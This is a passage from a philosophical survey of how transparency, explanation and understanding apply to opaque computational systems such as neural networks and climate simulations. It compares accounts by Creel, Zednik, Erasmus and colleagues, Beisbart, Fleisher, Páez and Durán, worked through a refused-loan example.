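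The distinction also helps explain why some techniques are useful even though they leave most of a network obscure. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, fits a simple weighted sum to a network's outputs for cases similar to the one being explained. For a diagnosis of flu, it might list sneezing, a headache and the absence of fatigue. Creel counts this as functional transparency about a single decision. Google's DeepDream starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the picture so that the network detects a chosen object more strongly. Its pictures of dumbbells also contained arms, which suggested to the researchers that the training pictures had never shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it. Creel counts this as run transparency, because it reveals a feature of the training data.

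This classification suits DeepDream better than LIME. As Creel acknowledges, the network never makes a short list of symptoms, so a doctor who has LIME's list knows a different rule from the network's, one that gives similar answers in similar cases. Whether knowing that rule is good enough depends on whether an explanation has to be true of the model's inner workings.

### Explanations for different people

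Creel writes about skilled people who build or use computational systems. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) also considers people who will never see the code, and uses explanation to clarify Humphreys's phrase "epistemically relevant elements". For Zednik, an element is relevant to a person if the person knows it and can cite it to explain another element or the system's output. Taken literally, this definition would make opacity impossible, because a process is opaque to a person only if the person does not know some relevant element. Zednik presumably means elements that the person could cite if they knew them.

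The same output can have several explanations. An engineer may explain it by the magnetisation of parts of the hardware, by strings of binary digits, or by a goal that those digits represent. Zednik regards all of these as legitimate, like explanations of human behaviour by neurons, mental computations, or beliefs and desires. But the engineer's explanations are not equally useful to everyone.

Zednik takes an example from Richard Tomsett and colleagues, a program that estimates the risk of a loan. Six groups of people have a stake in it:

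- bank tellers, who enter the data and receive the output
- office staff, who decide on the loan
- applicants
- earlier customers, whose records the developers used for training
- the developers themselves
- regulators

Zednik matches explanations to these groups using the work of David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. Marr explained a system at three levels: what it computes and why, how it does so, and where in the physical machinery this happens.

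The teller needs to know *what* goes in and comes out, such as the applicant's income and date of birth, and which output represents the risk. To repair and improve the program, the developer needs to know *how* it gets from one to the other. An applicant is more likely to ask *why* the program classifies them as a risk, and expects an answer about income or debts. The question of *where* matters mainly to people who work on the hardware. A complete list of weights may help the developer but would be useless to the applicant, and "your debts are too high" would not help the developer find a fault.

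Creel also borrows from Marr, but only his two lower levels. A regulator who had all three of Creel's forms of transparency would know how the bank's program works, but might still need to ask whether what it computes is a sensible measure of risk, a question that Zednik's framework includes.

Beisbart objected that if people's interests decide what is relevant, a process stops being opaque to anyone who loses interest in it. Zednik can avoid this problem because what people need to know depends on their role. A regulator who loses interest still lacks the knowledge that the job requires. But this standard can be very low. A teller who knows only which boxes to fill in and which number to pass on knows everything the role requires, so the program would be transparent to that teller. It seems better to say that the teller has an answer to one question about a system that is otherwise opaque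 to them.

### Do neural networks already have explanations?

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that scientists can explain neural networks as they explain anything else, however complex the networks are. They think many researchers confuse explanation with understanding in believing that more accurate networks are harder to explain because they are more complex.

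They begin by saying that every explanation has something to be explained, information that explains it, and a process that connects the two. They then apply four standard theories from the philosophy of science to a real medical network. The network has 18 layers and sorts mammograms by breast density, since dense tissue raises the risk of cancer. Researchers trained it on 41,479 images, and in clinical use its classifications into four density categories matched those of experts 90 per cent of the time.

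| Theory of explanation | What does the explaining | Applied to the mammogram network |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | Laws and facts from which the result follows logically | The image's numbers, all the weights and connections, and the rule that the most probable category wins together imply the classification |
| Inductive-statistical | Statistical laws and facts that make the result probable | The training procedure and the training images make it probable that the network's classifications are accurate |
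| Causal-mechanical | Causal processes and their interactions | The image passes through the layers, whose units exchange signals until a category comes out |
| New mechanist | Parts and activities that regularly produce the result | Units and layers receive, process and send signals, from the input of the image to the final category |

An explanation can become more complex and still be an explanation. Suppose that a law *L* and some facts *E* logically imply a result *x*. If we replace *L* with a hundred more detailed laws that together imply *L*, then *x* still follows. For example, a magnet explains why a steel ball rolls across a table. Adding the friction, the distance and the full laws of magnetism and motion makes the explanation harder to follow, but it still explains why the ball rolls. The same holds for causes and mechanisms, since a mechanism can have a million parts.

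The argument is weakest for statistical explanations, because a new fact can change how probable the result is. Erasmus and colleagues say that a faulty BRCA1 gene explains a patient's breast cancer because it makes cancer more probable, and that it could not explain the cancer if it didn't. A further fact can therefore sometimes invalidate a statistical explanation. Whether it does depends on what the fact is, not on how many facts there are, so the general point about complexity still holds.

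It follows that even the largest network has an explanation. Complexity can, however, make the network harder to understand, because understanding depends partly on the person. Erasmus and colleagues point out that recent theories generally require a person who understands something to have an explanation of it and to meet some further condition, such as grasping that explanation. People can therefore explain something without understanding it, as students often do, but they must be able to explain it in order to understand it.

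A radiologist who is given 18 layers of weights as an explanation may object that they understand no more than before. Some philosophers would say that this is not really an explanation, because they think an explanation succeeds only if it gives its audience understanding. Erasmus and colleagues reply that people can choose whichever of the four theories suits their purpose, and that these philosophers accept the common structure of explanations and merely add a condition to it. Their main reply is that if understanding requires something besides an explanation, the radiologist may fail to understand because that other thing is missing.

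This is a good reply about the word "explanation", but it doesn't make the network transparent to the radiologist. Transparency is a relation between a system and a person. If it were enough for an explanation to exist, every network with published weights would be transparent to everyone, including patients who don't know what a weight is. The deductive explanation is also just the network's calculation written out as an argument, so someone who has it is in the same position as someone who has the parameters and the input, and the calculation is no shorter. Andrés Páez concludes instead that traditional explanations of opaque systems are impossible and that researchers should aim directly at understanding.

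### Turning one explanation into a better one

Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as something a person does to an explanation to produce a more understandable one. On their account, a network is interpretable if someone can do this with an explanation of it. A radiologist given an explanation in terms of the network's weights may therefore be able to get a more understandable one through interpretation.

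The simplest way to make an explanation easier to follow is to replace an unfamiliar term. If an explanation refers to a variable *v* that matters to the classification, and investigators find that *v* stands for tissue that looks white on a mammogram, the new explanation can refer to that tissue instead. Another way is to find a shorter argument from the same facts to the same conclusion, as a mathematician might with a computer's very long proof.

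Another way is to explain fewer cases. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of a number, *h*(*x*) = |*x*|, so that both −3 and 3 give 3. Someone who cares only about positive numbers can use the simpler rule *f*(*x*) = *x*, which gives the same outputs for them. Erasmus and colleagues call this a *local* interpretation, because it covers only some of the cases that the original explanation covered. A doctor who asks which parts of one mammogram led to its classification also wants a local interpretation.

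A third way is to replace the network's function *f* with a simpler function *g* that gives similar outputs. One measure of how far apart they are is the squared difference between their outputs, added up over all inputs:

∫ (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² d*x*

A decision tree can in principle approximate a network as closely as anyone likes, but a close match to a useful network usually takes a very large tree, and a small tree is less accurate. A person who insists on a perfect match may therefore end up with a tree that is no easier to follow than the network. The tree can still help someone who is more familiar with trees. Erasmus and colleagues note that, similarly, someone can understand a sentence in one language but not an equivalent sentence in another.

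On this account, explanation techniques make existing explanations more understandable. A network's output on a mammogram already has an explanation, but a heatmap that marks the important parts of the image may provide the first one a radiologist can use. However, Erasmus and colleagues make "more understandable" part of the definition of interpretation and leave open what makes an explanation understandable. Without an answer, nobody can tell whether a given interpretation has succeeded. Their account therefore needs a theory of understanding to determine when a network is transparent to someone.

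### Explaining the model or what it is about

Even people who agree on a theory of explanation may want explanations of different things. Facchini and Termine observe in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* that computer scientists usually regard decision trees as transparent and deep networks as opaque, but other specialists disagree. Neuroscientists who study vision may find a deep network more transparent than a set of rules, because it shows how something built a little like a brain could recognise objects. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find the tree and the network equally opaque, since neither reveals the mechanism.

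Facchini and Termine use the term *access opacity* when people cannot locate the relevant elements of a system or work out what they do. The training data, the training procedure and the finished model can each be opaque in this way. For example, when a robot learns while moving around a city, it is practically impossible to determine afterwards which experiences influenced it. Developers may also convert data irreversibly into a format that the network can process but people cannot interpret. The procedure and the model each have five levels of description, from a general statement of what they compute down to the activity of the hardware. A biologist may need only the top level, while a computer scientist checking for errors may need several.

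*Link opacity* occurs when a model does not give scientists enough information about the causes, mechanisms or laws behind the phenomenon it models. Facchini and Termine criticise Creel's classification for considering only the computational system and so missing this problem. They are right that scientists often want to learn about the world from a model, but it is odd to call every failure to provide such knowledge "opacity". A bathroom scale does not show why someone has gained weight, yet its workings may be clear. Similarly, the biologist's decision tree is transparent but does not explain the disease.

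Florian Boge draws a similar division between h-opacity, which is about a model's workings, and w-opacity, which is about what it represents. His definition of h-opacity, quoted in Stein and Raidl's *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), is narrower than Greif's because it concerns how a deep network changes its function "in response to data". Boge considers w-opacity characteristic of machine learning. The dumbbell pictures illustrate the difference. They showed Google's researchers part of what the network had learned, that arms went with dumbbells, but not how training had produced each weight. A record of every change to the weights would have explained how training produced them, but might never have led anyone to notice the arms.

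Greif points out that the same elementary operations can model very different things, so complexity is not the only reason for this gap. To learn what a computer model represents, people have to look beyond the individual operations to the whole model and its interpreted output, such as a map or a graph. Greif allows a partial exception when the thing being modelled is itself a kind of computation, because the program's steps may then correspond to steps in the world.

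On this view, scientists can be ignorant of some internal details, as long as they can still recognise the parts that represent something. But the relevant level of description depends on the question. A scientist asking which part of a simulation represents the oceans needs a higher-level description than the arithmetic, while a programmer looking for a rounding error has to examine the arithmetic.

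### Explaining how a network learned

Stein and Raidl separate the opacity of a network's predictions from *learning opacity*, a lack of understanding of how its weights develop during training. An engineer whose network fails to learn needs this understanding, but few loan applicants do. Researchers would also like to explain some surprising effects of training, such as a network fitting even the errors in its training examples and still doing well on new ones.

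Training usually starts from random weights and changes each of them slightly, many times over:

new *w*ᵢ = old *w*ᵢ − ε × ∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢ

Here *L* is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are. The fraction is the rate at which the loss changes as weight *w*ᵢ changes, and ε sets the step size. The researchers know this rule, the data and the code, so they have full access to the process. Stein and Raidl argue that the process remains opaque to the researchers for three reasons, all familiar from the study of complex systems such as the weather.

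One reason is feedback. How fast each weight changes depends on the current values of the other weights, so every step affects how the whole network changes later. Stein and Raidl suggest that this may be why researchers struggle to find a manageable theory of how the weights of realistic networks develop. Researchers instead run experiments and generalise from them, with the usual risks of statistical reasoning. Some published findings about networks have proved impossible to reproduce.

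Training can also be sensitive to how it starts. A standard illustration of such sensitivity is the rule

*x*ₙ₊₁ = 4*x*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ)

It gives about 0.530 after ten steps when started from 0.51, but about 0.996 when started from 0.52. The evidence for networks comes from changing the method of choosing the random starting weights, rather than from making tiny changes to the weights themselves. In one experiment, changing a single parameter of this method determined whether a network learned successfully. In another, the choice of method changed the error rate on new examples by up to 12 percentage points. Stein and Raidl admit that people may disagree about whether such changes in method are small.

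The third reason is that the network is sensitive to its training data, including the order in which it receives the examples. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang found that altering one training image, in a way that people could not see, reversed a model's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

These findings show convincingly that full access is not enough for understanding. Stein and Raidl also conclude that learning opacity is not due to people's cognitive limits and may be partly irreducible. This is harder to accept, because they judge understanding partly by whether researchers can anticipate the broad effects of their choices without exact calculation. That ability depends on what researchers know and can grasp, and it can improve. For example, Kaiming He and colleagues analysed how the size of signals changes from layer to layer and used this analysis to derive an initialisation method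 that worked where an older one failed.

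## Transparency as understanding why

Erasmus and colleagues left open what makes an explanation understandable. Other philosophers start by asking what it takes to understand why something happened, and count a system as transparent to the people who understand why it gives its results. On this view, an explanation is one way to gain that understanding, and studying a diagram or experimenting with the system may be others.

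### What someone who understands can do

Understanding why something happens takes more than knowing why. Páez's *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* describes someone who has often heard in the media that greenhouse gases are warming the earth but has never thought about how they do it. This person knows why the earth is warming but could not say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883.

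The philosopher Alison Hills spelled out the difference as a set of six abilities. Let *p* be what happened and *q* the reason for it. Someone who understands why *p* can

- follow another person's explanation of *p*
- explain *p* in their own words
- conclude from *q* that *p* is true, or probably true
- conclude from a slightly different reason, *q*′, that a slightly different result, *p*′, would follow
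- give *q* as the right explanation when told that *p*
- give *q*′ as the right explanation when told that *p*′

The person who follows the news can probably repeat the explanation and name greenhouse gases as the cause, but cannot reason about variations. Beisbart gives most weight to the two abilities that involve *p*′ and *q*′, because the other four show only that people can work with what they already know about *p*. Examiners can also test for these two abilities by changing a question to see whether a student has merely memorised the answer.

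Many philosophers have concluded from such lists of abilities that understanding is a kind of know-how, like being able to ride a bicycle. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, argues that these are the same cognitive abilities people have when they know ordinary facts. For example, someone who knows that the last train leaves at eleven can work out that they would miss it at midnight, which hardly takes a special practical skill. The dispute makes little difference to transparency, since a person needs the abilities on either view.

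### Whether understanding needs an explanation

Most of the abilities Hills describes involve giving or following explanations. In *No Understanding without Explanation*, Strevens (2013) defends the "simple view" that a person understands why something occurs if and only if they grasp a correct scientific explanation of it.

Grasping an explanation takes more than knowing that it is correct. A student may learn from a reliable teacher that Newton's laws imply Kepler's laws of planetary motion, without seeing how. Strevens denies that this student understands Kepler's laws. But people can grasp an explanation without being able to construct it themselves. Many people understand the tides, although they could not have worked out the explanation from the physics of gravity.

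The explanation must also be correct. Some creationists believe that a great flood formed the Grand Canyon in about a year. They may grasp every part of this story and feel that they understand how the canyon formed, but they don't. Strevens allows that a scientific model can be correct despite deliberate simplifications. For example, the ideal gas model leaves out long-range forces between molecules. Strevens interprets this as a claim that these forces make no difference to Boyle's law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume and is approximately true.

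The philosopher Peter Lipton (not Zachary Lipton, who wrote about simulatability) thought that people can understand something without an explanation of it. Khalifa's *The Role of Explanation in Understanding* sets out Peter Lipton's argument. Explanations give people knowledge of what caused something, whether it had to happen, whether it could have happened, or how it fits a wider pattern. Peter Lipton identified understanding with this knowledge, which people can also get in other ways.

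One of his examples is an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Someone who plays with it may come to understand why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky without being able to put this into words. Peter Lipton held that what a person cannot make explicit is not an explanation. Strevens replies that the person has grasped an explanation but can't state it.

Another example is Galileo's argument that heavy objects do not fall faster than light ones. If they did, a light object tied to a heavy one should slow it down, but the two together are heavier and so should fall faster than the heavy one alone. Peter Lipton thought that anyone who sees this contradiction understands why falling does not depend on mass, even without knowing the physics. Strevens answers that the argument relies on intuitions about how things fall. The listener has grasped part of the correct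 explanation if these intuitions belong to it, and otherwise only seems to understand.

In a third example, a boxer has agreed to lose in the tenth round, but his opponent knocks him out in the fifth with a lucky punch. Peter Lipton held that a spectator who knows only about the agreement can understand why the opponent won. Strevens says this spectator has the wrong explanation.

The disagreement about the orrery is mostly about the word "explanation". Both philosophers could say that an engineer who has learned how a program works by experimenting with it understands the program, even if the engineer can't describe what they have learned. The disagreement about the boxing match is more important, and Strevens is right about it. Suppose a bank rejects everyone under 21, but its computer has already rejected a 20-year-old because of their debts. A clerk who knows only the age rule can tell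 that the rejection was inevitable, but would give the applicant the wrong reason.

Khalifa takes a middle position, arguing that people can understand without an explanation, but that a good and correct explanation is the ideal for measuring how much they understand. He argues that for each of Peter Lipton's examples, some explanation would provide everything the person already understands and more. Other sources of knowledge also lead to understanding less dependably than explanations do. For example, suppose a bank rejected an applicant. The argument "Either the bank rejected the applicant or unicorns exist; unicorns do not exist; therefore, the bank rejected the applicant" is sound, but it does not help anyone understand why the bank rejected the applicant.

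This is a sensible way to treat partial understanding. It may not work as well for large neural networks, because Khalifa requires that people be able to know the better explanation without superhuman effort. If the only complete explanation of a network's output is the whole calculation, no one can reach that ideal.

### Why a climate model gives 0.44 metres

Beisbart uses this work on understanding to define opacity as a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. This is close to the ordinary English meaning of "opaque", which is difficult to see through or understand. A person's ignorance of a method is not enough to make it opaque, because they may never have looked into it. An opaque method also need not be impossible to understand, since people can sometimes overcome opacity with effort.

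Scientists run a simulation to learn its outcome, so for Beisbart the relevant question is why that outcome arose. A method is opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and to understand why its typical outcomes arise. These scientists have set up the simulation and have just run it for the first time, so they already know its model and how the program implements it.

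The climate model HadCM3 gave a rise in average sea level of 0.44 metres from 1990 to 2100. Beisbart considers three ways to explain this outcome:

- The *physical* explanation starts from the state of the computer's hardware and uses physical laws, such as those for electric circuits, to derive its final state. It then translates that state into a sea level.
- The *computational* explanation starts from the numbers in the computer and goes through all the calculations of the algorithm. It assumes that the hardware works properly, and also ends with a translation into a sea level.
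- The *representational* explanation starts from the state of the simulated climate in 1990 and applies the model's own laws for the atmosphere and the ocean. It assumes that the program solves the model's equations closely enough.

The physical explanation depends on tiny details of the hardware, and the computational one contains too many complicated calculations, so people cannot know either. But they can know the representational explanation. The scientists already know the starting state and the model's laws. Their usual tests of the program give them confidence that it solves the equations correctly, so they can see from the run that this state and these laws lead to 0.44 metres. Beisbart concludes that it is not too difficult to know why the outcome arose.

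This knowledge is very modest. It amounts to saying that the simulated sea rose by 0.44 metres because the simulated climate started in a certain state and followed certain laws. If the model had given 0.32 metres from the same starting state, scientists could have given the same explanation. Knowing why would therefore be too weak a standard of transparency on its own.

Understanding why is much harder, because the scientists would have to reason about variations. They would have to work out how far the sea would rise if they changed the part of the model that describes clouds, and what change to that part or to the starting state would have given 0.32 metres instead. They cannot solve the model's equations exactly, and approximating the solution by hand would take too many steps. Reasoning about the hardware is no easier.

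The number of calculations is therefore only part of the problem. Someone who could reliably reason about variations from the model's laws alone would understand the simulation without following the arithmetic, and checking every step may not give a person that ability. In John Conway's Game of Life, for example, each square on a grid turns on or off depending on how many of its neighbours are on. Anyone can learn these rules in a minute, but it is very difficult to understand how they produce a complicated pattern.

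Scientists can change the model and run it again, but Beisbart argues that this does not make the simulation easy to understand, because each run takes a lot of computing time. On one type of processor, a low-resolution version of HadCM3 took about four hours to simulate a month. At that rate, simulating the 110 years from 1990 to 2100 would take about 220 days.

This reply does not carry over well to machine learning. A network that assesses loan applications may give an answer in a fraction of a second, so a bank can try thousands of variations in an hour. If computing time were the main obstacle to understanding, such networks would be quite transparent.

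A better reason comes from a climate study that Beisbart cites. In 2007, Collins and colleagues varied several parameters in their simulations and found only small changes in global temperature and in how efficiently the ocean took up heat. They wrote that the next stage would be "to understand why". They had the answers to some what-if questions but did not think they understood those answers. This suggests that Hills's abilities require people to reason their way to an answer rather than get it by running the model.

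Lenhard observed that people who run a model many times can learn what to expect from it. Beisbart agrees that this helps, but points out that they often learn only the direction of a change, for example that rainfall increases with a certain parameter. Knowing only the direction would not be enough for engineers who need to know how high to build a sea wall. Beisbart leaves open whether a person and a computer might together count as a single agent that understands, in which case running the model would be part of that agent's own reasoning.

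Beisbart's definition refers to average scientists who have just set up a method, so it describes the method rather than its relation to any particular person. A simulation may be opaque by this definition but transparent to a scientist who has studied it for ten years.

### Defining transparency for each person affected

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defines transparency, interpretability and explainability relative to a stakeholder, meaning anyone who develops, uses or is affected by an AI system. A system is transparent, or equivalently interpretable, to a stakeholder if that person can understand it well enough. It is explainable to a stakeholder if it comes with a method whose output explains a decision and puts the person in a position to understand why the system made it.

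According to Fleisher, a person understands something if they grasp an explanation of it that contains information about causal patterns, which are regular ways that changing one thing changes another. Grasping the explanation requires accepting it and being able to use this information. For example, a loan applicant might learn that large debts make a refusal more likely, and conclude that paying off a credit card would improve their chances. Fleisher allows that there may be other ways to understand.

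These definitions cover all three of Burrell's sources of opacity, since each can prevent someone from understanding a system. They also help clarify what a bank owes an applicant when it refuses a loan. If the bank says the applicant's income was too low, that must have caused the refusal, and the applicant must be in a position to understand it. A false reason does not meet this obligation, even if the applicant happily accepts it.

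The definitions make "transparent" and "interpretable" synonyms, although many researchers use "interpretable" for models simple enough to understand without a separate explanation method. The definitions also don't specify how much understanding is sufficient.

Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, develops a formal logic of such degrees. A child may understand why the earth orbits the sun well enough for a primary school by saying that the sun's gravity keeps it going around. A physics student needs to know more, and a panel of experts may require more still. In Wei's notation,

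U*ᵢⁿφ*

means that person *i* understands why *φ* is true by the standard at level *n*. Level 1 is a minimal understanding and level 2 is the everyday kind. A higher level can represent a typical scientist's understanding, and ideal understanding means meeting the standard at every finite level. Anyone who meets a stricter standard for some fact also meets the weaker ones. The logic can also express that one person understands why something is true better than another.

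This shows why "sufficient" needs a standard, but Wei deliberately leaves open what makes one standard stricter than another. For AI systems, that is hard to decide. A developer may know what would happen if part of a network were removed, while a loan officer knows how the network would treat a self-employed applicant. We can't say which of them understands the network better without first deciding which kind of knowledge matters more.

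### From explaining a system to using it

In 2019 Páez argued that research on explainable AI should start from what people need in order to understand. Explanations in the traditional sense must be true, and Páez thinks people cannot find true causal explanations for opaque networks. But people can learn from representations that are not literally accurate. A subway map, for example, alters the distances between stations but is useful as long as it has the right lines, stations and intersections.

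The most suitable aid also depends on who uses it. A doctor or parole officer who uses a computer system is not expected to become a computer scientist, and may have little time to study a description of the system. Páez found that none of the methods in a large survey came with a real experiment on how long people take to understand the simpler model the method offers.

Páez also argues that people cannot understand a decision without understanding something about the model that made it. Someone needs to know how the atmosphere works to answer what-if questions about global warming, and the same should apply to a network. A list of the factors that mattered most in a decision, such as one from LIME, therefore provides only what psychologists call functional understanding, like knowing that an alarm clock rings because its owner set it for seven but knowing nothing about its circuits. Páez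 warns that people with only this kind of understanding can't tell whether a model's patterns will still hold when conditions change.

This view is too pessimistic about lists of factors. Fleisher describes a network that could distinguish photographs of wolves from those of huskies. LIME revealed that the network was relying on snow in the background. A developer who knows this can foresee that the network may fail with a wolf on grass, which is the kind of change in conditions that worries Páez.

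Páez prefers simpler models, such as decision trees, that approximate a whole network and come with clear information about their limits. A tree fitted only to the network's outputs reveals no more about the network's internal mechanism than LIME does, but it covers more cases and shows how several factors combine.

Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, goes further and recommends replacing the term "explainable AI" with "understandable AI". Páez criticises Erasmus and colleagues for treating a trained network as a set of laws from which its outputs follow. This is a reasonable objection to their deductive explanation, because laws of nature are general and a network's weights are particular facts about one object. Páez also says that nobody can verify the values in a network's hidden layers, partly because many different sets of weights can give equivalent results. This is less convincing, because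 the problem affects people who see only the outputs, and anyone who has the network's files can read the weights.

Under the new proposal, people show they understand a system by using it successfully. They might work out what would happen if an input changed, correct a fault, improve the system, or game it. The person's purposes determine what counts as success. Observers can test this kind of understanding without guessing what the person is thinking, and different people may use different aids to reach it.

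Páez therefore criticises researchers who offer explanations without testing them on people. In one survey, only 36 of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations included user studies. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, such as "if your income had been £3,000 higher, you would have received the loan". Páez objects that this explains how to change the decision but not why the change would work. Many counterfactual methods also assume that each input can change independently of the others, although a person who gets a better-paid job may also have spent less time with their employer.

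Van der Waa and colleagues gave people advice from a computer system and asked them which factor had decided the advice and what the system would advise in new situations. Counterfactual explanations did not help with either task. Rules helped people identify the deciding factor, but not predict the advice in new situations. These results support Páez's doubts about counterfactual explanations, but they also suggest that rules may not be sufficient.

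Successful use of a system is easier to test than understanding in general, but a single success is weak evidence of understanding. An applicant might discover by chance that leaving a box blank gets a loan approved, without understanding anything about the system. Páez can reasonably reply that understanding also requires a grasp of how the parts of a system depend on each other. An examiner would then need to give the applicant several tasks, including some in which leaving the box blank doesn't work.

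### One refused loan

Suppose a neural network refuses someone a loan, and the bank uses LIME to produce a list of weighted factors. The applicant's debts and short credit history have weights of 0.5 and 0.3 towards refusal, and their steady income has a weight of 0.2 against it. The accounts so far differ in what they would require of anyone who sees this list, including the applicant.

| Account | What a person needs | Who the person is | Whether truth is required | A possible test |
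|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humphreys | Knowledge of every relevant element of the process | Any given agent | Yes | Ask about an agreed list of elements |
| Durán and Formanek | The ability to survey every step of the justification | Any given agent | Yes | Have the person check the run by hand |
| Zachary Lipton's simulatability | The ability to step through the whole model in a reasonable time | A human user | Yes | Have the person calculate an output |
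| Predictability | Correct expectations about outputs | Any user | Only of the predictions | Compare predictions with new outputs |
| De Regt and Dieks | The ability to see a theory's consequences without exact calculation | Scientists who use the theory | No | Ask roughly what would follow from a change |
| Creel | Knowledge of the algorithm, the code or the run | Skilled builders and users | Yes, but an approximate rule may help | Ask for the rule, or the source of an error |
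| Zednik | An answer to the question that their role raises | Each stakeholder | Yes | See whether the person can do their job |
| Erasmus and colleagues | An explanation that someone can make more understandable | Whoever interprets it | Yes, but an interpretation may be approximate | Needs a theory of understanding |
| Hills | Six abilities to use and vary an explanation | Anyone | Yes | Ask about similar cases |
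| Strevens | A grasp of a correct explanation | Anyone | Yes, apart from harmless simplifications | Ask how the result follows |
| Beisbart | Knowledge and understanding of why outcomes arise, without great difficulty | Average scientists | Yes for knowledge | Ask about variations in causes and outcomes |
| Fleisher | Enough understanding of the system or its decision | Each stakeholder | Yes for reasons owed to people, but models may simplify | See whether the person can use the causal patterns |
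| Páez | Success in using the system | Each stakeholder | No, if the aid is accurate enough for its purpose | Give the person several practical tasks |

For Humphreys and for Durán and Formanek, the network remains as opaque as before, because the list does not contain the network's steps. The list also does not make the network simulatable in Zachary Lipton's sense, for the same reason. By the standard of predictability, the list may help with very similar applications, but a loan officer who used it to predict decisions about people with much higher incomes might do no better than guessing. De Regt and Dieks would ask whether the applicant can see roughly what would follow from a change such as lower debts.

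The list gives the applicant functional transparency, one of Creel's forms, but does not reveal whether an error occurred during this run. On Zednik's account, the list may answer the applicant's question but not a developer's. Erasmus and colleagues would call it a local interpretation if the applicant finds it more understandable than the network's weights.

Strevens would say that if the list is wrong about whether the applicant's debts made a difference, the applicant does not understand the refusal, however reasonable the list seems. Peter Lipton could accept that the list provides some understanding even if it is not an explanation, as long as the applicant gains knowledge from it. Khalifa would add that a good and correct explanation would provide more understanding.

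Hills would expect the applicant to answer further questions. The applicant can repeat that their debts were too high, but may not know whether halving them would be enough, or what would happen if their income fell at the same time. A list of separate weights helps least when factors interact. An accurate list would make it easier to know why this one refusal occurred, but it may not answer these further questions, so Beisbart would still call the network opaque if average scientists found them difficult.

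For Fleisher, the network is explainable to the applicant if the list enables them to understand the decision, even if they do not understand the whole network. Under the classification in Páez's earlier paper, the list would be merely functional. By Páez's later standard, the bank would have to test the list. It could show applicants their lists and several altered versions of their applications, and ask them which versions the network would approve. An applicant who did well on varied tasks of this kind would understand the network well enough for their own purposes, even if the list was not quite accurate. But if the list named debts when the network had refused the applicant because of their address, the bank would still owe them the true reason.

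## Relying on opaque models without making them transparent

A doctor who consults a diagnostic program may only want to know whether to believe its answer, and a medical researcher may want to understand a disease rather than the program. Some philosophers argue that neither of them needs the program to be transparent.

Juan Durán and Emily Sullivan defend the two best-known versions of this view. Durán accepts that nobody can follow every step of most large computations, but argues that people can still have justified beliefs about the outputs. According to Sullivan, people can understand the world with a deep network's help as long as they know in general terms how the network works, even though its designers don't fully know how it arrives at its outputs. Sullivan grants that opacity can prevent people from understanding the network itself.

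### Justified belief from a reliable process

All empirical science involves some uncertainty, because reasoning from observed cases to new ones can always go wrong. Peters (2024) suggests in *Living with Uncertainty* that demanding full transparency before trusting an AI system may therefore be asking too much. This is a good reason not to demand certainty, but it doesn't establish what would be enough to justify trust.

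Durán and Formanek answer with *computational reliabilism*, adapted from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Goldman held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. He compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from that machine makes it likely that the next will be good too, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. Durán and Formanek similarly hold that scientists are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process.

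Since nobody can survey all the steps of a large simulation, the evidence that it is reliable has to come from elsewhere. Durán and Formanek list four sources:

- verification and validation, which check the program and its fit with the world
- robustness analysis, in which scientists build several different models, see whether they all give the same result, and look for the structure that produces it
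- the record of earlier successes and failures with the same methods
- expert knowledge

They consider verification and validation stronger than expert knowledge, which can be idiosyncratic. Robustness analysis helps expose results that are due only to how a model was built. If only one of ten models predicts a drought, for example, the prediction may come from a poor simplification in that model.

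Durán's *Beyond Transparency* (2026) extends the account to machine learning and sorts the indicators of reliability into three types. *Technical performance* covers accuracy, error rates, the handling of data and tests on unfamiliar cases. *Computer-based scientific practice* covers how well a system incorporates accepted theories, concepts and expertise. The *social construction of reliability* covers replication, criticism and debate, through which communities decide whether to accept the results. Durán compares this to trust in a microscope, which depends on the laws of optics, the user's skill, and a scientific community that can judge the user's reports.

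### An arthritis drug for COVID-19

Durán's main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and research papers. In 2020 a team led by Peter Richardson used it to look for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19. The search identified baricitinib as a candidate, an arthritis drug that acts on proteins involved in the virus's entry into cells and in immune signalling.

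Durán finds indicators of all three types. The system's search method, which follows the most promising path through a web of data, already had a good record in similar tasks. The web represented accepted relationships between diseases, genes and drugs, and doctors and chemists had contributed their expertise. After the team announced the result, other researchers debated it. One of them, Favalli, warned that baricitinib would also weaken the body's antiviral defences and could harm patients with poor immunity. Richardson's team largely accepted this limitation, and further laboratory tests supported the original proposal.

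Durán then imagines a system that proposes the same drug purely by finding patterns in data. Researchers would not be justified in believing this system's answer without first running clinical trials and connecting the answer to what scientists already know about the disease.

High accuracy is not enough to make a model reliable either. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as evidence that the original success was not due to overfitting. Durán still denies that the network is reliable, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network used no established knowledge about crime.

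These cases show that reliability requires more than a good score, but they are less convincing as examples of doing without transparency. Richardson's team could see in the web of data how baricitinib was connected to the relevant proteins, and Durán himself describes this as a way of making the system transparent. Anyone who checks whether a system incorporates accepted theories must also know something about its contents. Computational reliabilism is therefore a good argument that people don't have to follow every step of a computation, but not that they can ignore its inner workings altogether.

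### Changed conditions and rare disasters

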